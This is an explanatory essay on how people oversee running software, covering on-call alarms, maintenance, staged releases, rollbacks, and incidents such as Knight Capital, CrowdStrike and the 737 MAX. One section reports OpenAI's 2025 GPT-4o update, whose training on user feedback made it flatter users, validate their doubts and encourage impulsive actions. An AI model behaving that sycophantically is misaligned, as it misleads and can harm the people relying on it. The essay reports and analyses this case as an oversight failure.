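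Alarms should rarely page the on-call engineer. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, responding to an incident takes six hours of work on average, including finding the cause, repairing the damage, writing the review and fixing bugs. A 12-hour shift therefore has room for at most two incidents, and a typical day should have none. If one fault pages somebody every day, the team will be overstretched as soon as anything else breaks.

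An engineer who is seldom paged gets little practice, which is the same problem Bainbridge described. Teams write procedures called playbooks (or runbooks), which explain what an alarm means, what to check and how to limit the harm. At Google, engineers also rehearse old incidents in a role-playing exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune. A playbook is most useful for a fault that someone has seen before. The engineer at the clothes shop was able to switch off payments without a playbook entry about courier codes.

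Playbooks also go out of date. *AI in SRE*, a 2026 article by Malesevic and Heiser on the same programme, reports that Google now uses AI agents to revise playbooks based on how engineers used them in incidents, and to draft new ones. Google is also adding alarms for unusual behaviour, because one fixed threshold can't suit a cloud product that different customers use in very different ways.

Other AI programs at Google collect evidence for the engineer. When an alarm goes off, one of them spends about two minutes gathering recent changes, error logs and similar past incidents, and attaches what it finds. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that, in a controlled comparison, giving engineers a suggested cause reduced the average time to get an incident under control by 10 per cent. They credit a second tool, which assembles the relevant charts, with a reduction of about 44 per cent, but that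 figure covers only the incidents the tool supports, which may be easier ones. Google also lets an AI agent respond first to some alarms and fix minor incidents by itself.

### The review after the incident

After a serious incident, the engineers write a "postmortem" that records what happened, why, and what they will change. According to the USENIX article, Google asks its engineers writing postmortems to look beyond the repair for something that would prevent the whole class of incidents. Its reliability engineers also aim to respond to individual alarms with engineering work that removes their causes. This is the learning function in Sheridan's list, and it mostly produces maintenance.

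People can't use a chance to intervene if they don't know about it, as a 2021 outage at Google showed. Google limits how much computing capacity each internal service may use, and a program automatically lowers the limit for any service that consistently uses less. That year, the program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a new limit well below what the service needed. Google's engineers had foreseen that such a calculation might be wrong, so the program delayed the reduction for several weeks to let someone object. But it wasn't set up to notify anyone, and the reduction took effect and a significant outage followed.

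On paper, this arrangement put a human on the loop with a generous veto. The engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated limits and much less to the usage figures it received. A reviewer who looked only for a broken component could have missed the problem, because the program had responded to a bad figure as designed.

Google's engineers now supplement their reviews with a method that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed for analysing accidents. They list each action a program can take, ask when it would be unsafe, and trace what information could lead the program to take it then. Each analysis takes weeks of an engineer's time, and together the analyses have found hundreds of possible system failures before any of them happened. The article doesn't estimate how many would have caused an outage, so the benefit is hard to measure. But the method can find a missing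 notification, which an ordinary alarm can't.

### Google's 50 per cent cap

Google's *Eliminating Toil* defines toil as work tied to running a service that tends to be manual, repetitive, possible to automate, reactive and of no lasting value, and that grows in proportion to the service. Answering pages is toil, but clearing up a messy set of alarms isn't, even though it's tedious, because it improves the service. The chapter opens with a rule from Carla Geisser, a Google engineer, that "you have a bug" if a person has to touch a system in normal operation.

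Google caps operational work at 50 per cent of each reliability engineer's time, averaged over several months, and expects the rest to go to engineering projects. The main reason is that operational work grows with the service. Suppose six engineers spend a third of their time on it, the equivalent of two full-time jobs. If the service triples in size and nobody changes how it works, operational work will take up all six engineers' time. At 1,000 times the original size, it would need 2,000 full-time engineers, so the team has to rewrite the system to eliminate most of the work.

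The cap also gives developers a good reason to build services that need less attention. When a reliability team has too much operational work, managers can send the excess back to the service's developers, as O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* explains. Those developers then have to deal with the service's faults themselves.

On-call duty sets a minimum on the time engineers spend keeping a service running. In a team of six where each engineer spends one week as first responder and another as backup in each rotation, everyone is on call for a third of their weeks. In a team of eight, it is a quarter. In Google's surveys, reliability engineers reported spending an average of about 33 per cent of their time on toil, though some reported none and others 80 per cent. The largest source of toil was non-urgent messages about the service, followed by urgent pages and then software releases.

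A task can count as toil even if it requires human judgment. If a service pages its engineers several times a day with difficult problems, Google treats their responses as toil until somebody redesigns the service. Google strongly prefers upkeep to watching and intervening. However, a team under pressure could reduce its toil by silencing an alarm without fixing the fault. The error budget offers some protection, because failed requests still count against it when no alarm sounds.

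Google isn't typical. Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026) found that 67 per cent of teams used dashboards or alerts to detect slow performance, but only 24 per cent used service targets or error budgets. The median respondent estimated that they spent 34 per cent of their time on toil, and a quarter put it at half or more. Just under half thought AI had reduced toil, with 60 per cent of directors saying so compared with 38 per cent of engineers without management duties. The survey covered more than 400 professionals, according to LogicMonitor (2026), which owns Catchpoint and sells monitoring software.

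### Why software in use has to change

Engineers usually divide maintenance by its purpose. *A longitudinal study of development and maintenance* (Davidsen and Krogstie, 2010) uses three standard categories. Corrective maintenance fixes faults. Adaptive maintenance keeps a program usable when its surroundings change. Perfective maintenance improves the program's performance or other qualities, or adds features for users. Many textbooks add a fourth category, preventive maintenance, for changes that make later faults less likely or later repairs easier.

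The clothes shop's staff would surely call the morning's repair a bug fix. Strictly, it was adaptive maintenance, because the code was correct until the courier changed its system. The new check for a warehouse scan was preventive. If the shop later let customers choose store credit instead of money, that change would be perfective. It would not help keep refunds under control and might introduce a new fault.

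Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who studied the growth of a large IBM operating system, argued in the 1970s that such changes never end. His law of continuing change holds that a program people use in the real world must be continually adapted or it becomes less and less satisfactory. Such a program, unlike one that only calculates square roots, contains assumptions that can become false as the world changes. Introducing the program causes some of those changes. Once refunds are instant, for instance, more customers may order three sizes of a shirt and return two, which the shop's managers didn't plan for when they set the limits.

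Lehman's second law states that a program grows more complicated as people change it, unless they work to simplify it. Repairs therefore make later repairs harder, so some maintenance work has to go into keeping the program simple enough to repair.

These "laws" are generalisations from experience with large systems, and they describe the maintenance a program needs, which it may not receive. Ojala and Cohn (2023), in *Software Maintenance as Materialization of Common Knowledge*, point out that not all released software is maintained. Nobody can know every line of a large program, so maintenance depends on people who remember how the parts fit together, and on tests and records that help others find out. After those people leave, the code can keep running and its alarms might still work, but the engineer they wake may not know how to repair the program.

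### How engineers spend their time

The best-known figures on maintenance come from Bennet Lientz and Burton Swanson at the University of California, Los Angeles. They sent a pilot questionnaire to 120 organisations and received 69 replies, which they and G. E. Tompkins reported in *Characteristics of application software maintenance* in 1978. A larger survey covered 487 organisations. Later writers often confuse the two surveys, and DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance* uses Lientz and Swanson's 1980 book to distinguish them.

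In the larger survey, programming staff spent about half their time on maintenance. Corrective work took 21.7 per cent of that maintenance time, adaptive work 23.6 per cent and perfective work 51.3 per cent. Most of the perfective work was enhancements that customers had asked for, which made up 41.8 per cent of maintenance time. Without them, maintenance falls from half of staff time to about 29 per cent. The full half is therefore poor evidence that oversight is mostly upkeep, because it includes many new features.

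The figures for corrective work may also be too low. In *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories*, Schach, Jin and colleagues (2003) examined actual changes to the Linux kernel, a set of compilers and a commercial real-time program. Between 53 and 57 per cent of the changes were corrective, compared with 17.4 per cent in the pilot survey. Schach and colleagues suspect that the managers in the pilot were guessing. Only about half of the managers claimed to have reasonably accurate data, and the researchers doubt that even those did. The managers may also have been reluctant to admit how many faults their software had.

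But counting changes can give a corrected comment as much weight as a rewritten module, and operating systems and compilers aren't much like the business software in the survey. The share of maintenance that fixes faults could plausibly be a fifth in one company and half in another.

Davidsen and Krogstie's survey is more useful for comparing watching with upkeep, because it includes the work of running systems and separates new features from other maintenance. In 2008, 67 Norwegian organisations estimated how their IT departments divided their time:

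| Work | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Technical operation | 23.7% |
| Correcting, adapting and improving existing systems, without new features | 23.5% |
| Helping users | 20.1% |
| Building new systems | 11.4% |
| Adding features to existing systems | 11.3% |
| Replacing old systems | 9.7% |

The surveyed IT departments spent almost equal time operating their systems and maintaining them. Monitoring is only part of operation, so they probably spent more time on maintenance than on monitoring. The survey didn't measure monitoring separately, so the gap can't be calculated. The figures are estimates, mostly from IT directors, and cover all of a department's software, much of which does nothing until an employee uses it.

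Newer surveys of programmers barely cover the work of watching a running service. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how they had spent the previous week. Meetings and communication took about 12 per cent of their time, writing code 11 per cent and debugging 9 per cent. Setting up monitoring was among the smallest items. The list of 16 activities, drawn from interviews with developers, had no entry for watching a running service. That omission matters more than the exact percentages, because only 8 per cent of those invited replied and the survey took place during a company-wide push on security.

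Other studies give different figures for coding, largely because they define it differently. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two surveys in which coding took 16 per cent of the week, and another study in which it took over 60 per cent, counting debugging and tidying old code. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers spent 29 per cent of their time writing code, 14 per cent debugging and 10 per cent running tests. None of these figures separates repairs to a live service from work on something new.

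Time is also a poor measure of how much harm each kind of work prevents. The clothes shop's engineer took perhaps a minute to switch off automatic payments. The service was then paying out about £600 a minute, with a few thousand refund requests open and nobody due in the office for hours. The programmer's repair took much longer and made it safe to turn the payments back on.

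## How does changing the software act as control, and how does it fail?

The programmer who repaired the clothes shop's refund service changed how it would handle every later refund. A mistake in the repair could therefore have cost the shop more than the original 40-minute fault. Companies that run large services put each change through a series of checks to prevent such mistakes. These checks are one of the main ways people control autonomous software.

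### One repair, from proposal to full use

More than 15,000 engineers at ING, a Dutch bank, make thousands of changes a month. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) describes what the bank requires for each one. An engineer registers the change, and the team estimates how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure would do. The product owner, who is responsible for the service, must approve the change and accept the risk. The team then installs it within an agreed period, checks whether it works, and records it as successful, successful with problems, failed or cancelled. European law requires banks to record, test, assess and approve all their changes.

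If the clothes shop had the checks of a large company, its repair would go through these steps:

| Step | What a person decides | What record is left |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Whether the repair is worth its risk | A ticket with the reason, the risk and the approver's name |
| Version history | What each edit contains | Every version of the code, with author, date and purpose |
| Review | Whether a second programmer accepts the edit | The reviewer's comments and approval |
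| Automated tests | Which cases to try | A list of tests passed and failed |
| Staged release | Who gets the new version first, and for how long | Which machines ran which version, and when |
| Comparison with the old version | What to measure, and how much worse is too much | The measurements and the verdict |
| Rollback | Whether to return to the old version, or let a program decide | The time and the reason |
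| Off switch | When to stop the service or one of its features | Who used it, and when |

The version history comes from a program that saves every edit. The shop can use it to see who last changed the line that reads the courier's code, and to restore the old line if the new one is worse.

Review and tests both depend on somebody thinking of the problem. Even a careful second programmer would probably have approved the original refund software, since nobody expected the courier to renumber its codes. Some companies now use software to help reviewers remember earlier mistakes. Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other companies' websites, uses AI programs to check every change against its engineers' rules, many of which were written after outages. When a program finds that a change may break a rule, people have to do an extra review.

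### Giving the change to a few users first

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its reliability handbook, explains how a staged release limits harm. The part of the service that gets the new version is called the "canary", and the rest is the control. If the new version fails 20 per cent of the requests it receives, releasing it to the whole service would make 20 per cent of all requests fail. Sending it only 5 per cent of requests reduces that to 1 per cent, and the engineers still find out that the new version is bad.

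Engineers can test a new release by running it on a small part of the service, the canary, and comparing that with a control that still runs the old version over the same period. Google's engineers warn against comparing the whole service before and after a change, because something else may have changed in the meantime. They recommend using at most a dozen measurements and running only one canary at a time. A release in the middle of the night is also a poor test, because many performance faults appear only under heavy load.

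At Meta, every change to code or settings has to pass automatic checks as it rolls out. KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, report that most of the company's release systems automatically return to the previous version if a check fails, while others pause and call the on-call engineer. Programmers can decide in advance how much worse a service can get before a check fails by setting the threshold. But most people in charge of a service never changed the default check, so Meta gained more from improving the defaults than from helping individual teams write better checks.

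False alarms were a serious problem because each one held up a release. Over one year Meta reduced the false-alarm rate from 12.1 to 2.7 per cent. One of its changes let programmers test a new threshold on 30 days of past data before using it. KL and colleagues give no matching figure for bad changes that got through, so some of the improvement may have come from looser checks.

### A fault that strikes once in 10,000 requests

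Imagine a website that handles a million requests a day. Its engineers give a new version 1 per cent of the requests on the first day, 10 per cent on the second and 50 per cent on the third. The new version has a fault that makes one request in 10,000 fail, at random. The probability of seeing at least one such failure in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

The probability of at least one failure from the fault in 10,000 requests is about 63 per cent, so there is more than one chance in three that the first day passes without one. Raising the probability to 95 per cent would take about 30,000 requests.

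A failure also has to stand out from the others. If 0.1 per cent of requests fail anyway, for unrelated reasons, the three days look like this:

| Share of requests | Requests that day | Chance that the fault appears | Average failures from the fault | Average other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 63% | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 500,000 | Practically 100% | 50 | 500 |

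The number of other failures varies by chance, typically by about 3 on the first day, 10 on the second and 22 on the third. A check that counts only total failures would probably not detect the fault until the third day. By then the fault would have caused about 61 requests to fail, compared with 100 if everyone had received the new version on the first day, so staging would hardly have helped. Engineers can do better by counting each type of error separately, as Meta's default checks do, because a new type of error stands out even if it happens once.

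A severe fault is much easier to catch. If the new version failed 20 per cent of requests, about 83 requests would fail in the first hour of the first day, when the engineers would normally expect fewer than one failure. If the new version were released to everyone at once, more than 8,000 requests would fail in that hour.

The clothes shop gets only about 1,000 refund requests a day. If it sent 5 per cent of them to a new version, that version would take 200 days to handle 10,000 requests. A small service therefore has to rely more on review, testing and limits such as the £100 cap.

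The calculation also assumes that every request has the same chance of triggering the fault. Some faults appear only under a particular condition, and a staged release can finish before that condition occurs. This happened at Google in 2025, according to the company's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes. Engineers released new code, which checked customers' quotas, one region at a time. The faulty part would run only when someone added a certain kind of policy, and nobody did so during the release. On 12 June Google added such a policy with some fields left blank by mistake. Its systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and the quota-checking program crashed in every region.

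Cyber Security News reports that Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had an off switch for the faulty part in place within 40. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the company said a "feature flag" would have exposed the fault before it reached customers. A feature flag is a setting that turns new code on for selected users and can turn it off again without anyone installing a new version. With a flag, the engineers could have staged the code's activation as well as its installation.

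### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million because of a change to one of its programs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

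The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anything had started it.

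In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight servers that ran the software, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

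At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began sending staff emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders resulted in 4 million trades involving 397 million shares.

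Senior staff noticed a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring program gave no alarms, fell behind when trading was heavy, and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them by heart. Knight also had no instructions for when to disconnect a malfunctioning program from the market, and the program continued to trade while the technology staff looked for the fault.

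In one attempted repair, they rolled back the software by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too, because the old version still contained Power Peg and the orders still carried the marker that started it. A rollback helps only if the old version is safe with the work it will now receive.

No second person checked the installation, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the event. There was also no off switch with a clear rule for using it once trading began. Installing the software in stages gave little protection, because the exchange's programme hadn't started and the servers presumably received no orders that would have revealed the mistake.

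Knight had also missed a chance to learn from an earlier error. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a check of the test data, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons. The 2012 losses nearly bankrupted the firm, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

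### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs on its customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. The company extensively tests new versions of this program, which it calls the sensor, before releasing them. It also sends the sensor small data files that describe new kinds of attack, so customers don't have to wait for a new version. In July 2024 one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the file caused the crashes.

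In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version of the sensor that could detect attacks on the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The feature's definition listed 21 pieces of information that a data file could check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Tests didn't reveal the mismatch because every test file accepted any value for the twenty-first item, so the sensor never had to look it up. The same was true of the first few files sent to customers.

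On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a file that required a particular value for the twenty-first item. An automatic checker approved the file because it relied on a definition that said the sensor would have 21 values. On customers' computers the twenty-first value didn't exist, so the sensor read memory beyond the end of the list. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed Windows as well. The sensor also loads early when a computer starts, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the affected machines got stuck restarting.

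CrowdStrike had tests and an automatic checker, but it didn't release this kind of file in stages. If it had sent the file to 1 per cent of those 8.5 million computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed. That would still have been serious, but a crash is the easiest fault to notice in a canary release. Rolling back quickly helped less after a full release, because a computer that keeps crashing can't easily receive a corrected file. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the Windows sensors to be back online.

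The company has since corrected the mismatch, added a check that prevents the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and begun testing every new file in the sensor's interpreter. It now releases new files to successively larger groups of computers, pausing after each group to collect measurements. Customers can also choose when and where to accept the files. Before that change, a hospital that deployed the sensor had less say over these files, even though its computers were at risk.

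CrowdStrike emphasises that the file was configuration data, not code. But data can decide what code does, so a company that releases code in stages and data all at once leaves a large gap in its control. Cloudflare had the same gap. It released software gradually, but changes to settings reached its whole network within seconds (InfoQ, 2026). Such changes led to two global outages, on 18 November and 5 December 2025. According to Cloudflare, the second lasted about 25 minutes and came from an attempt to protect customers against a newly discovered security flaw.

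Releasing a security update in stages leaves the last group of customers exposed to attack the longest, which is a good reason to send it to everyone quickly. Even so, a delay of an hour or two would often be enough to catch a file that crashes every computer it reaches. Cloudflare now releases most of its settings in stages, with automatic rollback. If its systems can't read a new file, they keep using the last one that worked.

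### How many outages come from changes?

Google's engineers estimated that roughly 70 per cent of outages came from changes to a live system, and Kapel and colleagues still repeated the figure in 2026. The closest published data are in Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which covers thousands of incident reviews from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37 per cent of the outages and new settings triggered 31 per cent, or 68 per cent in total. Changes in user behaviour came next, at 9 per cent, and hardware accounted for 2 per cent.

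These figures are old and come from one company. Newer sources also list changes as a leading cause but don't give a comparable percentage. The Uptime Institute's 2026 report lists failures in managing settings and changes as the most common cause of network outages, according to a summary on longform.social. Dubie reports in Network World that ThousandEyes, which monitors the internet, also found that changes to settings frequently caused major disruption in 2025.

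More recent research at ING found that staff made about 175,000 changes in the year to October 2023. Around 2.4 per cent of them, or about 11 a day, caused a serious incident. The true number may be higher, because the researchers relied on staff to name the responsible change in their incident records. DX, which sells tools for measuring programmers' work, gives an industry benchmark of 4 per cent for changes that fail. In 2026 it also found that the rate was fluctuating more at many companies, and that AI had amplified the fluctuation.

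Nearly all changes are therefore harmless, but there are so many of them that they trigger most outages at a company like Google. The change often exposes a problem that was already there, like the mismatch that had been in CrowdStrike's sensor for five months. When Google's engineers looked for underlying causes rather than triggers in the same reviews, they attributed 41 per cent to faults in software and under 7 per cent to poor planning of the release.

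Changing software is thus both the main way to control it and a main cause of its failures. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of changes every day. The company used to forbid all changes at critical times such as the holiday season. This reduced the risk but slowed the programmers down, and the company now mostly estimates the risk of individual changes instead. Researchers at the bank ING have built a similar tool, which scored planned changes more accurately than the bank's existing rules. They intend it to flag the changes that need a closer look and leave the approval to people.

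A long freeze also leaves known faults in place while the world around the program changes, which was Lehman's objection to leaving software alone. When the freeze ends, the waiting changes may go out in a large batch. Google's engineers prefer frequent, small releases because there is less to search through when something breaks, and less to undo. Even a company with a strict freeze has to let urgent repairs through, and these are hard to check properly in a hurry, as Cloudflare's December outage showed. Some repairs don't work at all, including several to driverless taxis. Companies also have limited staff to install security fixes.

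### When the software is a trained model

The clothes shop's programmer could find and correct the line that misread the courier's code. A language model such as GPT-4o, which ran ChatGPT in 2025, has no line of code that makes it flatter people. Its behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers that its developer adjusts through training, and nobody can find the ones responsible for flattery and edit them by hand.

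OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company changes a model. The model writes responses to a range of requests, and OpenAI uses several "reward signals" to score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's staff choose the signals and their weights, but they have to test the model to find out what the combination has produced.

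In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o with several adjustments, including a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each adjustment had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The new model agreed with people too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

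OpenAI had used most of the steps in the clothes shop's table. The new model generally did well in automated tests. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared the results with the old model's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it. The company had to decide whether the testers' vague worry outweighed the good results, and it released the model.

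The comparison failed because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, which OpenAI had also just used to train the model, so a model that had learned to please people was bound to score well. A longer trial with more users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Staff spent the next two days reading users' feedback and watching internal measurements, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This was quick and reduced much of the harm, but it left the model unchanged. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about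 24 hours so that the service would stay stable.

Rollback worked well here, and it matters more for a trained model than for ordinary code because the developer can't quickly correct the fault itself. But it is also less precise with a model. The clothes shop could restore one line of code and keep the rest of a release, whereas OpenAI had trained all its adjustments into a single model, so when it returned to the old version, users presumably lost whatever the update had improved along with the flattery.

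Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned trials with volunteers who would give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even small updates, because it had released this one without much explanation. The largest change is that problems with a model's personality or honesty can now block a release even when the measurements look good, which gives more weight to testers' judgment. Testers' hunches are sometimes wrong too, so this will probably delay some good updates. OpenAI didn't say how many testers have to object, or how strongly, to block a release.

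## How are aircraft, medical devices and trading systems supervised?

OpenAI decided by itself when to release and withdraw its flattering model, but companies whose software flies aircraft, doses patients or trades shares have less freedom. Depending on the industry, a regulator may require approval for each change, order changes, or set rules for the people who write the code.

### Aircraft

Pilots monitor an airliner's automatic systems and can take over from many of them, but they can't change the software. The airline's engineers can only install versions that the manufacturer and its suppliers have written and the aviation regulator has approved.

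When a fault could endanger other aircraft of the same type, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, a legal order to inspect, repair or modify them. According to *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), anyone operating an aircraft covered by a directive must comply with it unless an authority grants an exemption. EASA is responsible for Airbus designs, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for Boeing's. Each usually adopts the other's directives for aircraft registered in its own jurisdiction.

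### The Airbus A320 returns to earlier software

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising from Cancún to Newark in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website. The crew diverted to Tampa.

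The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the BEA, the French accident investigators. The autopilot stayed on throughout. More attentive pilots could hardly have prevented the injuries, because they had no warning and the aircraft had recovered almost before they could react.

Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computer, or ELAC, which controls the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Some A320s and their sister models had a recent version, L104. On 28 November Airbus told airlines to go back to the previous version, L103+, and the same day EASA and the FAA both required this before each aircraft's next flight. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where engineers could do the work. EASA justified the urgency by the worst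 case, in which the elevator would move by itself so violently that the aircraft would break up.

The FAA normally asks for public comments before it makes a rule, but it judged the danger too great to wait for them (*Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes*, 2026). It estimated that the order covered 2,007 American aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change, at three hours of labour each. The software could be reloaded between flights, though ch-aviation understood that older aircraft needed new hardware. Airbus (2025) reported on 1 December that fewer than 100 of the about 6,000 aircraft that might have been affected worldwide still needed the change.

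Three days is fast for a fleet of that size, but the order came 29 days after the JetBlue flight, and the other aircraft with L104 kept flying in the meantime. Most of the delay was spent working out what had gone wrong, so installing the software faster wouldn't have shortened it.

The reversal was also quick because the older version, L103+, had already been in service, and the aircraft could fly safely without whatever L104 had added. When Knight Capital restored its old trading code, that code was not safe to use.

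### What investigators have found since

Airbus said at the time that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the flight computers. Dewi Daniels, an engineer who has worked on aircraft software for nearly 45 years, describes in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026) how a single high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory or processor. The main protection on airliners is duplication. For example, three channels might do the same calculation and vote, so that two correct answers outvote a corrupted one. Software can also help. On the Airbus A380's landing gear, Daniels and other programmers kept three copies of all critical data so that the program could detect a damaged copy and restore it from another.

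This explains how a software update could make an aircraft more vulnerable to a physical event. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels didn't check and the software didn't protect well enough, but calls this a guess. Airbus had released no further details by May 2026.

The official findings are more cautious than the news coverage. The NTSB lists a "concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor, and its investigation is still open. The French notice does not mention radiation and attributes the drop to a likely switchover between flight computers. These explanations may be compatible, since a corrupted value could make one computer fail and another take over. JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, attributed the fault to the aircraft's second ELAC, which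 its engineers replaced.

Passengers have sued JetBlue and Airbus. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their lawyers dispute the radiation explanation and allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault during switchovers. The allegation is unproven. If there was such a fault and it predated L104, the reversal might not have removed it.

EASA replaced its emergency directive in July 2026, after consulting on a draft in April. The new directive keeps the ban on L104 and lets airlines install other approved computers as well as L103+. In it, EASA still describes the ELAC's malfunction as only a possible contributing factor. The regulators had ordered changes to thousands of aircraft on a suspicion that they still had not confirmed eight months later. That was sensible because the change took a few hours and might have prevented a crash.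 Acting on a suspicion would be harder to justify if the change were slow or risky.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and a function its pilots didn't know about

Boeing relied on 737 MAX pilots to deal with a fault in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people in total.

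According to the FAA (2020) summary of its review, a false reading from one sensor was enough to make MCAS push the nose down. The pilots could raise it with a switch that moved the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail. But five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS could push the nose down again. Each time, MCAS moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of how far the stabiliser had already moved. After several rounds, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

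Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to an MCAS failure in about four seconds. This assumption was one reason Boeing put the failure in a less severe category, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic", CBS News reported. Boeing never told the FAA about this result. It later made MCAS more powerful and let it operate in more conditions, but didn't repeat the safety assessments.

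The Lion Air pilots also didn't know that MCAS existed, because Boeing told airlines about it only after the crash. In a passage of its *Final Committee Report* quoted by AirInsight, the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing asked to remove references to MCAS from the crew manual just hours after the FAA approved the more powerful version, and that the FAA agreed. A message meant to alert pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

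The attention experiments described earlier tested people who knew what they were looking for. The Lion Air crew faced several alarms at once and did not know that MCAS was moving the tail. Calling this a failure of monitoring would be unfair, because Boeing relied on the crew to counter MCAS without giving them the information they needed.

After the first crash, the FAA's quickest remedy was another instruction to pilots, a directive of 7 November 2018 that required crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself. The FAA meant this as a temporary measure and told Boeing to work on the software. Four months later, with the software still unchanged, the Ethiopian aircraft crashed. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019.

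The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Boeing couldn't revert MCAS to an earlier version, as Airbus reverted its software to L103+, because no safe version of MCAS had ever been in service. FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. In the new software, MCAS compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the nose is too high, and stops before the pilots lose the ability to control the aircraft.

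The FAA also decided that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system must no longer depend on how quickly pilots carry out an emergency procedure. A wider search found another, extremely unlikely failure in which safety did depend on their speed, so Boeing added a program that detects and stops false commands from the flight computers. Pilots also received new training and eight new or revised procedures.

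### When "the pilots can handle it" is a good answer

In autumn 2026 the FAA faced a milder version of the same decision. During an aborted landing, the 737 MAX's flight management software can stop giving automatic guidance on climbing and descending. On 2 October the agency concluded that this was not a safety risk "because pilots retain full control of the aircraft" and the cockpit indications are clear (reported in Ostrower, 2026, *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions*).

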